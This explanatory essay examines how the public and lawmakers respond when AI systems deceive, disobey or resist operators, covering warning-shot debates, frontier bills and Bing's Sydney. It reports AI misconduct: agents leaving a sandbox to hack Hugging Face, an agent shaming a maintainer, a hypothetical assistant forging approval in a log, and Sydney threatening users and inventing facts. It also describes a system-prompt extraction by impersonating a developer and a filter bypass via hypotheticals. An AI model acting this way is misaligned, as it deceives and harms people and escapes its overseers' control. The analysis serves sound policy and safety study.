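# Public and political responses when AI systems visibly deceive, disobey or resist their operators

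## What counts as misbehavior, a warning and a rule

AI systems sometimes act against the people who run them. Since Bing's Sydney chatbot unsettled users in February 2023, AI systems have threatened people, lied about their work, resisted shutdown in tests and, in July 2026, broken into another company's computers. None of these events caused mass harm. Some drew wide public comment, some led legislators to introduce bills, and people still disagree about what the events mean.

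Two questions about such events are easy to confuse. One is whether the public sees them as signs that people could lose control of AI, or as something smaller, such as a bug or advertising. The other is whether they lead to binding rules for the companies that build the most capable systems. An event can frighten many people without changing any law. A government can also act quickly because of a different worry. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic, which then cut off all its customers because it could not check nationality in real time, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Ted Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the models' hacking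 ability prompted the controls, a concern about capability rather than disobedience.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow, one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it first on a very large body of writing, then to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. On its own it can only produce words, so it can threaten a user but cannot carry out the threat. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

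An agent is a model joined to tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. If someone asks an agent to repair a website, the software around the model passes it the request and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times without a person reading each step. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists running computer code, conducting financial transactions and interacting with critical systems among the things agents can now do.

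Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems. It might have no internet connection and hold only copies of files. A sandbox is software that people configure, and it can have gaps that let a program reach outside systems.

### Misbehavior and its neighbors

The operator of an AI system is the company or person who runs it and whose instructions it is supposed to follow. The word also covers the system's developer and its users, though their wishes can conflict. Misbehavior is an AI system deceiving its operators, resisting shutdown or acting against instructions. An imaginary pharmacy with an AI assistant shows how this differs from other things that go wrong:

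- Misuse: a customer uses the assistant to draft a forged prescription. The system does what a person asks, and the person is the problem.
- Ordinary error: the assistant tells a caller that the shop closes at eight when it closes at six.
- Harmful content: the assistant encourages a teenager to stop eating for a week.
- Misbehavior: the pharmacist has forbidden the assistant to order stock without her approval. It places an order anyway and enters her approval in the log.

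Specialists make roughly the same distinctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labor market. Under malfunctions, it treats reliability separately from loss of control. Its examples of unreliability are fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

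Misbehavior can be hard to tell from error. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misread a file name. The deletion looks more like misbehavior if the operator had plainly forbidden it, and more so if the agent then reports that the folder was empty. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) had to make this distinction for thousands of cases in *Scheming in the wild*, a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals at odds with those of a system's developers or deployers, and they instructed their automated classifier to "default to mundane error" in doubtful cases. Misbehavior is a wider category than scheming because it also includes open refusals to shut down. Both labels describe what a system did compared with what its operators had asked for, whether or not it has anything like a human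 motive.

### Elicited and spontaneous

Misbehavior is elicited when it appears in a scenario researchers built to test for it. For example, they might give a model a goal, let it read about a plan to replace it, and give it a way to interfere. Misbehavior is spontaneous when it arises in use or testing without anyone trying to produce it.

Researchers can run staged scenarios many times, changing one detail at a time, without anyone getting hurt. But Shaffer Shane and his co-authors collect several objections to them, some from people who ran the experiments. A scenario may push the model toward the bad act, or read so much like a story about an evil AI that the model plays the part. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. And these tests can show that a model is able to do something when prompted, but not how often it does it unprompted.

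To remedy this, they looked for spontaneous cases. They gathered about 3.4 million posts from the social network X, dated between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, that mentioned AI and carried screenshots or links to chats. Language models filtered these down to 895 credible reports of 698 separate incidents. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts about the subject in general rose 1.7-fold. The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer turned the code down, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him.

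The 698 incidents are decent evidence that such conduct occurs outside laboratories, but weaker evidence of how common it is. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave 516 of them the lowest qualifying score, which they used when the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor or the report raised some doubts about credibility. The reports also come from people who chose to post them, and the count would rise if more people ran agents, even if each agent behaved as before.

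Some misbehavior is spontaneous but begins during a test. In the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the testers wanted to measure hacking skill, and nobody had asked the agents to leave the sandbox. Lawmakers treat such cases differently. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes certain deception of a developer reportable if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Deception that turns up during a test of something else can therefore still count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal proposal, has nearly the same wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a much broader exclusion, for anything that occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is testing by deliberate attack). Tom's Hardware pointed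 out that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, even though its sponsors cited the attack in its favor.

### Loss of control and warning shots

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The assistant in the example above has misbehaved, but the pharmacist has not lost control of it, because she can cancel the order and switch the assistant off.

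That definition falls in the middle of a wide range. At the strict end, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for advanced systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is at the loose end. Its list of qualifying conduct, as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, begins with a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. The pharmacy's unauthorized order might qualify under that wording. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the same study notes that a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event.

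Stix and her co-authors, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, propose grading events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. They want sharper terms because vague ones encourage people to raise false alarms over small events, which feeds skepticism about large ones, and also make early warning shots harder to recognize.

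A warning shot is an event with limited harm that shows a much larger danger is real. It is usually clear that the harm was limited, and people mostly disagree about whether the event is evidence of a larger danger. That depends on how much the event and the danger have in common, so the answer is probably different for a chatbot's insult than for an agent's break-in. Political scientists and AI researchers had theories about whether anyone heeds warning shots well before most of these events took place.

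### Three readings of the same event

People often interpret AI misbehavior in one of three ways. Some take it as a warning about control. They argue that if this system disobeyed its instructions, a more capable one could do so with worse results, and that developers should have to prove they can contain what they build. Others see a fault that engineers can fix, such as a badly configured sandbox, excessive permissions or a careless prompt. Still others see publicity, and discount the story because a company that describes its product as dangerous is also describing it as powerful.

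Three reactions surfaced within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Some lawmakers wanted a shutdown law, skeptics blamed sloppy engineering, and others called the episode a publicity stunt for both companies. Thubron reported all three in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* and found the publicity-stunt suggestion easy to believe.

One event can support more than one of the competing readings. An agent may get out of a sandbox both because an engineer left a gap and because the agent looked for gaps while pursuing its task. The company may then publicize the true story for selfish reasons. A news report that Ted Lieu's office reposted as *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* combined two of the readings when it said that flaws which models can exploit may catch even top developers off guard.

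An incident caused only by a bug can still be a reason to worry about control. Stix and colleagues expect that loss of control could begin either with misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those of its operators, or with a malfunction that involves no such difference. They argue that malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

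The readings lead to different expectations. If an event was a local fault, fixing it should end the problem, but if it was a warning, similar conduct should appear in other models and at other companies even after the fix. The publicity reading is mostly about why a company told the story, so it is less convincing when the victim or an outside investigator independently gives the same account. Even then, critics can still argue that the company exaggerated.

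### What counts as a frontier rule

Frontier rules are binding duties on the developers of frontier models, such as audits, incident reports or a working means of shutdown. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, is a clear example. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, calls it the first frontier AI law. The law applies to developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Violations carry civil penalties.

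Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. The House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act omits that condition, so a harmless escape could be reportable.

Voluntary pledges can closely resemble frontier rules on paper, but a company can rewrite its own pledge. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and that most risk management remains voluntary. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient to protect the public, and gave this as a reason to act. Brookings's *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as a shift from self-regulation to statutory duties with penalties.

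Content rules and sector rules are binding. A content rule governs what a system may produce, as a ban on sexual deepfakes does. A sector rule governs one kind of use, for instance by requiring a doctor to confirm an AI system's diagnosis. But if a legislature passed either one after an agent had broken into a company's network, the agent's developer would be no more obliged than before to keep its agents contained.

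### Five questions for every case

Breaking the two opening questions into five narrower ones makes it easier to compare events as different as a chatbot's threats and an agent's intrusion.

1. Did the public name the system's own conduct as the problem?
2. Did lawmakers cite the event?
3. Did their proposals postdate it?
4. Do the proposals bind frontier developers?
5. Were the proposals enacted?

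The first question separates alarm about a system from anger at a company's carelessness or at a human attacker. The next two guard against crediting an event with a law that was coming anyway. SB 53 is in force and binds frontier developers, but its findings cite a policy report and testimony at legislative hearings, not any incident. Since frontier rules can pass without a warning shot, an event that comes before a law did not necessarily cause it.

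The AI Kill Switch Act shows why we need to ask separately whether a response cites an incident and when the response began. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office cited the incident in a release that day, saying that an OpenAI model had gone "rogue" and hacked its way into Hugging Face. But the bill text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, and OpenAI did not disclose its models' part in the attack until the week the bill was introduced. The attack may have sped up the bill or brought it more attention, but it is very unlikely to be why Lieu had a bill drafted.

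## Earlier arguments over whether a warning would be heeded

By 2022, researchers who worried about losing control of AI were arguing over what governments would do after a limited but unmistakable failure. Some expected it to bring regulation. Others doubted this, because COVID-19 had killed millions and governments still had not banned the riskiest virus research. Political scientists had by then spent almost forty years studying how disasters lead to new laws, and their findings include evidence for both sides.

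### The case for expecting regulation

Imagine that an AI agent gets out of a test and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. Nobody dies, and the developer's records show what happened. To conclude that regulation would follow, we need five premises:

1. The public and officials both notice the event.
2. They blame the AI system and the company that built it.
3. They expect worse to come and want developers restrained.
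4. Someone has a workable proposal ready.
5. Politicians have a reason to adopt the proposal, and do so before they turn to something else.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, mostly defends the premises about blame and restraint. It argues that COVID-19 is a poor guide because people see a pandemic as a natural event, with no industry to blame. It predicts that AI research would come close to shutting down if the media could blame a big technology company's AI lab for millions of deaths. Its main precedent is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which has not been conclusively shown to have killed anybody.

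The idea that a ready proposal and willing politicians are needed comes from John Kingdon, the political scientist who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his theory as three streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for attention, the policy stream holds proposed solutions, and the politics stream covers who is in office, what interest groups want and what officials take the national mood to be. In the hospital example, the outage is the problem, a draft law on containing agents is the proposal, and the politics might be a committee chair whose voters are angry.

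All three have to come together during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the proposal may have to exist before the event. The early draft of the AI Kill Switch Act fits this theory.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined "focusing event" precisely enough for researchers to study. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues use, covers sudden, relatively rare events that harm a particular place or group, or reveal possible future harm to one, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. An AI escape that hurts nobody could qualify by revealing possible future harm. Birkland calls events that fit the definition "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention they will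 get.

Real disasters have had mixed effects on policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of these events changed which issues dominated their field, and that interest groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it. DeLeo and colleagues credit the Exxon Valdez oil spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress and bringing about the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get a great deal of attention but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that such opportunities arise as experience of a problem builds up. If that holds for AI, a run of incidents is more likely to bring regulation than one dramatic failure.

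### Three Mile Island, 1979

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares four kinds of disaster, including nuclear accidents. The most useful case for this debate is the accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at one of the plant's two reactors. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

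Two days later Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. Roughly 140,000 people left the area. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the roughly two million people around the plant received an average dose of about one millirem, a fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry within two weeks. When it reported in October, it faulted the operators' training, the control room and the NRC itself. The NRC expanded a recent program that stationed its inspectors at plants. In August 1980 it issued a rule that tied operating licenses to emergency plans covering about ten miles around each plant.

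*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* also claims that the Three Mile Island accident led to regulation so heavy that new plants stopped making economic sense. But US utilities had ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, so the industry was in trouble before the accident. Three Mile Island is good evidence that an almost harmless accident can change safety rules, but much weaker evidence that one can stop a technology.

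The Three Mile Island accident also had several features that an AI incident may lack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had operated since 1975 and could write binding rules without waiting for Congress. When the AI debate took shape in 2022, no US agency licensed AI models, so legislators would first have had to create that power. Television crews could film the cooling towers, whereas an escaped agent mostly leaves log files, and the company that holds them can decide who reads them. The evacuation also gave many people a personal memory of the danger, even though the radiation did them little harm.

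Investigators also identified what had gone wrong, down to the valve, so the regulator had specific things to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI developers can do the same in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developer retrains it until the behavior is rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

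Readers who replied to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* added further differences. One pointed out that nuclear rules reduce the country's future growth, a loss voters notice less than public spending on pandemic preparedness. AI rules would have the same advantage. But a country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil by acting alone, while AI research can move abroad.

### The comparison with COVID-19

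Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, had argued the opposite in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), posted on LessWrong under the name So8res. In early 2021 he had been urging people who worried about AI to practice on pandemic policy first. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them.

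He argued that governments had failed an easier test. COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet no global ban followed on the research he wanted stopped. That research had little money behind it, and he described the economic pressure in its favor as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". He expected governments to do worse on AI, where the commercial incentives to ignore safety are enormous and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. His argument does not depend on whether the virus came from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to justify a ban.

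Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. Others cited nuclear non-proliferation as a harder problem that governments had handled better. But Kaj Sotala recalled a researcher's finding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". That would explain the bans on chemical weapons and on the gases that damage the ozone layer, and would suggest that AI will be hard to restrict.

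Soares also assumed that campaigners had made a serious attempt to influence pandemic policy. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, one reader asked what campaigns anyone had run, and said that pandemic policy in the UK had been easy to influence. Another described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of a US spending bill, partly for lack of grassroots support. If the campaign was small, its failure shows less about how governments respond to pressure.

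DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because it was neither sudden nor local, and US policymakers knew about the virus weeks or months before the general public. Congress passed eleven laws in response between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package, but none aimed to prevent another pandemic. This supports Soares's observation that prevention did not follow. Congress may have neglected prevention because it was busy with a continuing emergency. That explanation might not apply to AI, since an incident that lasted a weekend would leave lawmakers free to think about the next one.

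Several safety researchers thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Evan Hubinger hoped a warning would change how companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind behaved, and Rohin Shah expected it to lead to more work on alignment and make it easier to persuade developers to adopt particular safety techniques, none of which would require a law.

In their replies, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave rough probabilities that differed over which step was least likely. Larsen gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did happen, he thought it about 80% likely that people would put more resources into safety and develop AI more cautiously, and about 70% likely that this would be enough, for a combined chance of less than 6%. Lifland thought a warning shot 75% likely, partly because he counted events that frighten people without closely resembling the real danger. But he put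 the chance that safety advocates would have a good plan at 50%, the chance that they could get it carried out at 35%, and the chance that it would turn a disastrous future into a good one at 5%, for a combined chance of 0.66%.

### How a warning could fail

The hospital outage in the earlier example could fail to bring regulation in several different ways, and the failures call for different remedies.

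People may not notice a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post that lists conditions a warning must meet, compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security community remembers it. In 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems and never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers in the southeastern United States queued for fuel and the White House got involved. The public responded more to the disruption than to the technical seriousness of the attack. If the same is true of AI, a system could do something very worrying inside a server and attract little interest. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* also questions whether fragmented media can still produce a shared moment like the Soviet launch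 of Sputnik.

People may also get used to AI systems misbehaving. Yudkowsky and Soares recall people arguing, around 2010, that the world would take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both had happened in laboratories by 2025, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as "a collective shrug". They expect each later attempt to be a little more competent and no more newsworthy. This conflicts with research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, in which repeated events build up pressure. The difference may be whether each event does visible harm, since people who lose something each time have a reason to keep complaining.

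A third possibility is that people notice the event and then explain it away. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the essayist Gwern argues that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so a skeptic can always call the event a minor bug, since patched. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted in reply to Soares that people would blame an evil chief executive and draw no lesson about AI in general. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* concludes that most of the preparation has to happen before the warning. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning after years of thinking about what such a system would mean, but someone who hadn't done that thinking might have seen a clever toy.

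One answer is to agree in advance on what evidence would count. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes that catching a model subverting security measures would be an adequate warning, provided that its actions only made sense as an escape attempt by a misaligned system. That condition would rule out some ambiguous cases, but skeptics could still find another explanation for the actions and restart the argument.

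Governments may respond weakly or to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist making a biological weapon with an AI system's help, and AI companies then saying they must hurry to build AI for defense. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts much the same response after a cyberattack. Even a new law may change little. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing programs. In a 2018 workshop paper, Birkland questioned the appealing idea that events make the real problem clearer and so speed up policies that address it.

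Some of the pessimists nevertheless think a warning could help if people prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the September 11 attacks, which US officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government used to justify invading Iraq, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A faction with a plan to restrict AI could use a small disaster the same way. This is close to Kingdon's point about having proposals ready. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost nobody is preparing in this way, and that doing so could matter most for ambiguous events.

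### What each side predicts

Some of the pessimists were already writing about chatbots that made threats or tried to escape in tests, while the LessWrong post that predicted regulation was about a major disaster. We can restate both forecasts to fit the later cases.

| | If warnings bring regulation | If warnings mostly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public reaction | People blame the system's conduct and its developer | People miss it, laugh at it or blame one careless person |
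| Repeated incidents | Pressure builds from one to the next | Interest fades unless the harm grows |
| Proposals | Lawmakers take up prepared drafts that bind developers | Lawmakers pay for defenses or regulate something else |
| Result | Frontier rules pass, with supporters citing the incidents | Bills stall, or companies offer voluntary pledges |

If Hubinger and Shah are right, developers will slow down or spend more on safety after an incident even where no law requires it, so their view needs a separate test.

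Hearings and new bills would be weak evidence for either side, because most disasters produce a burst of official attention. Enacted rules would be much stronger evidence, but they take time. The Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the NRC's emergency-planning rule took about as long after Three Mile Island. So the absence of a federal law in early December 2026, less than five months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, would be only weak evidence for the pessimists. Signs that lawmakers had already lost interest would be stronger evidence.

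## Bing's Sydney chatbot, February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, that combined web search with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. OpenAI had released its own chatbot, ChatGPT, ten weeks earlier, and it gained a hundred million monthly users within two months (Halpern, 2023, *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, hoped the new Bing would force Google to respond and said he wanted "people to know that we made them dance."

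Microsoft gave people access gradually from a waiting list. The chatbot could search the web and write about what it found, but it could not send an email, run a program or do anything else outside the chat window.

The first problems were ordinary errors. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) recounted in *Bing* that Dmitri Brereton checked the answers in Microsoft's launch demonstration and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's finances. Within a week, users were posting screenshots of stranger behaviour.

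### What people asked and what the chatbot wrote

A chatbot of this kind receives written instructions before the user's first message, and the user doesn't normally see them. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got Bing's by falsely telling the chatbot that he was an OpenAI developer configuring it and asking it to print the full "Sydney document". It printed a list of rules that gave its codename as Sydney, prohibited it from disclosing that name, and required it to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Several people got almost the same text by other methods, which persuaded Willison that it was real. Gwern thought some of it was invented, because it referred to abilities the system could not have had.

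Von Hagen posted the rules on Twitter. He then gave the chatbot his name, asked for its honest opinion of him, and asked which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. The chatbot searched the web, found his posts and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

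He had provoked it to some extent. He had tricked it earlier, his posts about the trick were in the search results, and his question raised the subject of harm. But he had not asked for a threat or told it to play a villain.

On February 12 a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked the chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had come out in December 2022, but the chatbot answered that it was not out yet. When the user pointed out that 2022 was in the past, the chatbot insisted that the current year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. As the argument went on, it wrote "You have not been a good user" and demanded an apology, a change of subject or a new conversation with "a better attitude". The user had only corrected a wrong answer, politely at first and then stubbornly. Willison wondered whether the screenshots were a prank but decided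 they were probably genuine, because they resembled other people's and the user's posting history looked ordinary.

The chatbot was also hostile to reporters. In a long conversation with Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, it complained about news coverage of its mistakes. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. O'Brien knew that the chatbot couldn't think or feel, but he told NPR that he found it deeply unsettling, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*.

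Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, had the most famous conversation with the chatbot and pushed it hardest. He talked to it for two hours on the evening of February 14. Roose (2023) described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and the *Times* printed the whole transcript, so readers could see who had raised each topic. The story ran on the paper's front page, as Mollman (2023) noted in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*.

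At the start of the transcript, Roose asked for the chatbot's codename and suggested "Sydney" himself. He then explained Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind where people hide their darkest traits, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It answered that it didn't know whether it had one. He asked it to tap into that feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". The chatbot warned him that this was an experiment and "not the real me", then said it was tired of the Bing team's control and wanted to be alive, lines that many newspapers quoted. When a safety filter deleted a list of destructive acts, Roose asked for the list again as a hypothetical and got it. When the chatbot asked to change the subject, he urged it "as a friend" to keep going. Roose clearly elicited these dark fantasies, and they may not count as misbehavior at all.

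The chatbot's declaration of love is harder to classify. It asked Roose whether it could tell him a secret, and when he agreed, it said that it was really Sydney, the name he had typed at the start, and that it was in love with him. Roose had said that he liked it, but he had not brought up romance. He then tried five times to change the subject: to its new responsibilities, any other topic, films, programming languages and buying a rake. It returned to love in every answer except the one about rakes, and it told him that he and his wife did not love each other. Roose did engage with the subject at times, asking why it loved him before he first tried to move on and remarking soon afterwards that it seemed lovestruck. But he never asked it to persist, so this part of the transcript is better evidence of spontaneous misbehavior than the lines about wanting to be alive.

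### Microsoft's explanation and its fix

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that 71% of ratings on the chatbot's answers were a thumbs up. Microsoft discussed weak answers on sports scores and financial figures before the hostile responses, which it described as "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone". The company had seen these in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft wrote that most people would not run into this, because it took a lot of prompting.

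That explanation fits Roose's conversation well, but not von Hagen's. The chatbot's threat to him opened with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction that, under the leaked rules, it was to use only at the start of a conversation. If those rules are accurate, the threat came in its first reply. The explanation only partly fits the argument about Avatar, because the chatbot became insulting while the user was still fairly mild.

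Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft had already tested Sydney on the public. Mollman reported that it had rattled users months before the launch. In logs that appear to date from November 2022, a user told Sydney that he wanted to report its behavior to its creator, and it replied that this was "a futile attempt" and that he was "either desperate or delusional". Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Judging by these logs, such feedback seems to have existed but not reached the people who decided on the launch. In an April 2023 account of its preparations, Microsoft wrote that it had used state-of-the-art methods before release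 to find and reduce potential harms.

On February 17 Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each consisting of a question and a reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. The company's *Updates to Chat* said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Willison noticed that the chatbot also began to decline questions about itself.

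The cap probably kept other conversations from deteriorating over two hours as Roose's had. It would not have stopped a threat in the first reply, so the refusal to discuss Bing may have mattered more in cases like von Hagen's. Both measures changed what users could do with the model but not its underlying tendencies. Microsoft soon relaxed the cap to six turns and added a setting that let users choose a more precise or more creative tone. By March it allowed ten turns per conversation and 120 a day, and Bing had reached 100 million daily users, as Windows Central reported in *Everything new for Bing*. In May Microsoft (2023) described the public preview as critical to the product's success.

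### What probably caused it

Most explanations of Bing's behavior start by comparing it with ChatGPT, which rarely threatened users even though its model also came from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Willison guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and relied on written rules.

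Gwern gave a fuller version in a comment on LessWrong. He proposed that Microsoft had taken a more powerful OpenAI model, probably GPT-4, and quickly trained it on examples of dialogue because the schedule left too little time to copy OpenAI's reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As evidence, he pointed to the chatbot's repetitive sentences, which are common in models without RLHF. He also cited a launch presentation in which Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, described the training at some length without mentioning RLHF.

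Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 about the dangers of rushing to use OpenAI's technology without training it more. Gwern regards his account, that Bing ran on a GPT-4 model without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as confirmed. Microsoft's statement does confirm the model, but the evidence that Microsoft left out RLHF is circumstantial.

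His account also explains how a chatbot could turn nasty with no plan to do so. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. If a user writes "you are wrong" and the model produces a slightly irritated answer, it then has to continue a transcript in which one party is irritated, and quarrels like that tend to get worse in the human writing it learned from. According to Gwern, RLHF had taught ChatGPT to return to a polite tone, while Sydney's replies drifted further and further from one. Willison suspected that the length of conversations also contributed, because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time and a long conversation may have pushed the original rules past that limit.

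Neither mechanism needs a long conversation if the web search results already describe a conflict. When von Hagen gave his name, the model's search results described a person who had attacked a chatbot called Sydney. Once journalists began writing about Sydney's threats, their articles could also appear in its searches. Gwern feared that this would make the behavior more common and leave descriptions of Sydney in the training data of later models.

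### What people took it to mean

Willison laughed at the examples all day and wanted some of the lines on a T-shirt. He thought people should recognize that the chatbot was a language model "predicting what should come next" and had been trained on too much bad science fiction. McGregor (2023) compared this kind of prediction to improvised theater in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*. Looking back the next day, Roose wrote that the model might have been drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human.

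The chatbot appears to have invented answers to suit the questions it was asked, which is a reason to distrust its statements about its own desires. In a lesser-known passage of Roose's transcript, he asked for the names of the engineers who had built it, and it gave him Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in cryptography textbooks. Asked for surnames, it produced Smith, Jones and Lee, with an anecdote about each engineer. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it replied that they used false names for security. It also told a reporter from The Verge that it had watched its developers through their webcams, a claim that *Bing Unbound* listed among the chatbot's wackier statements.

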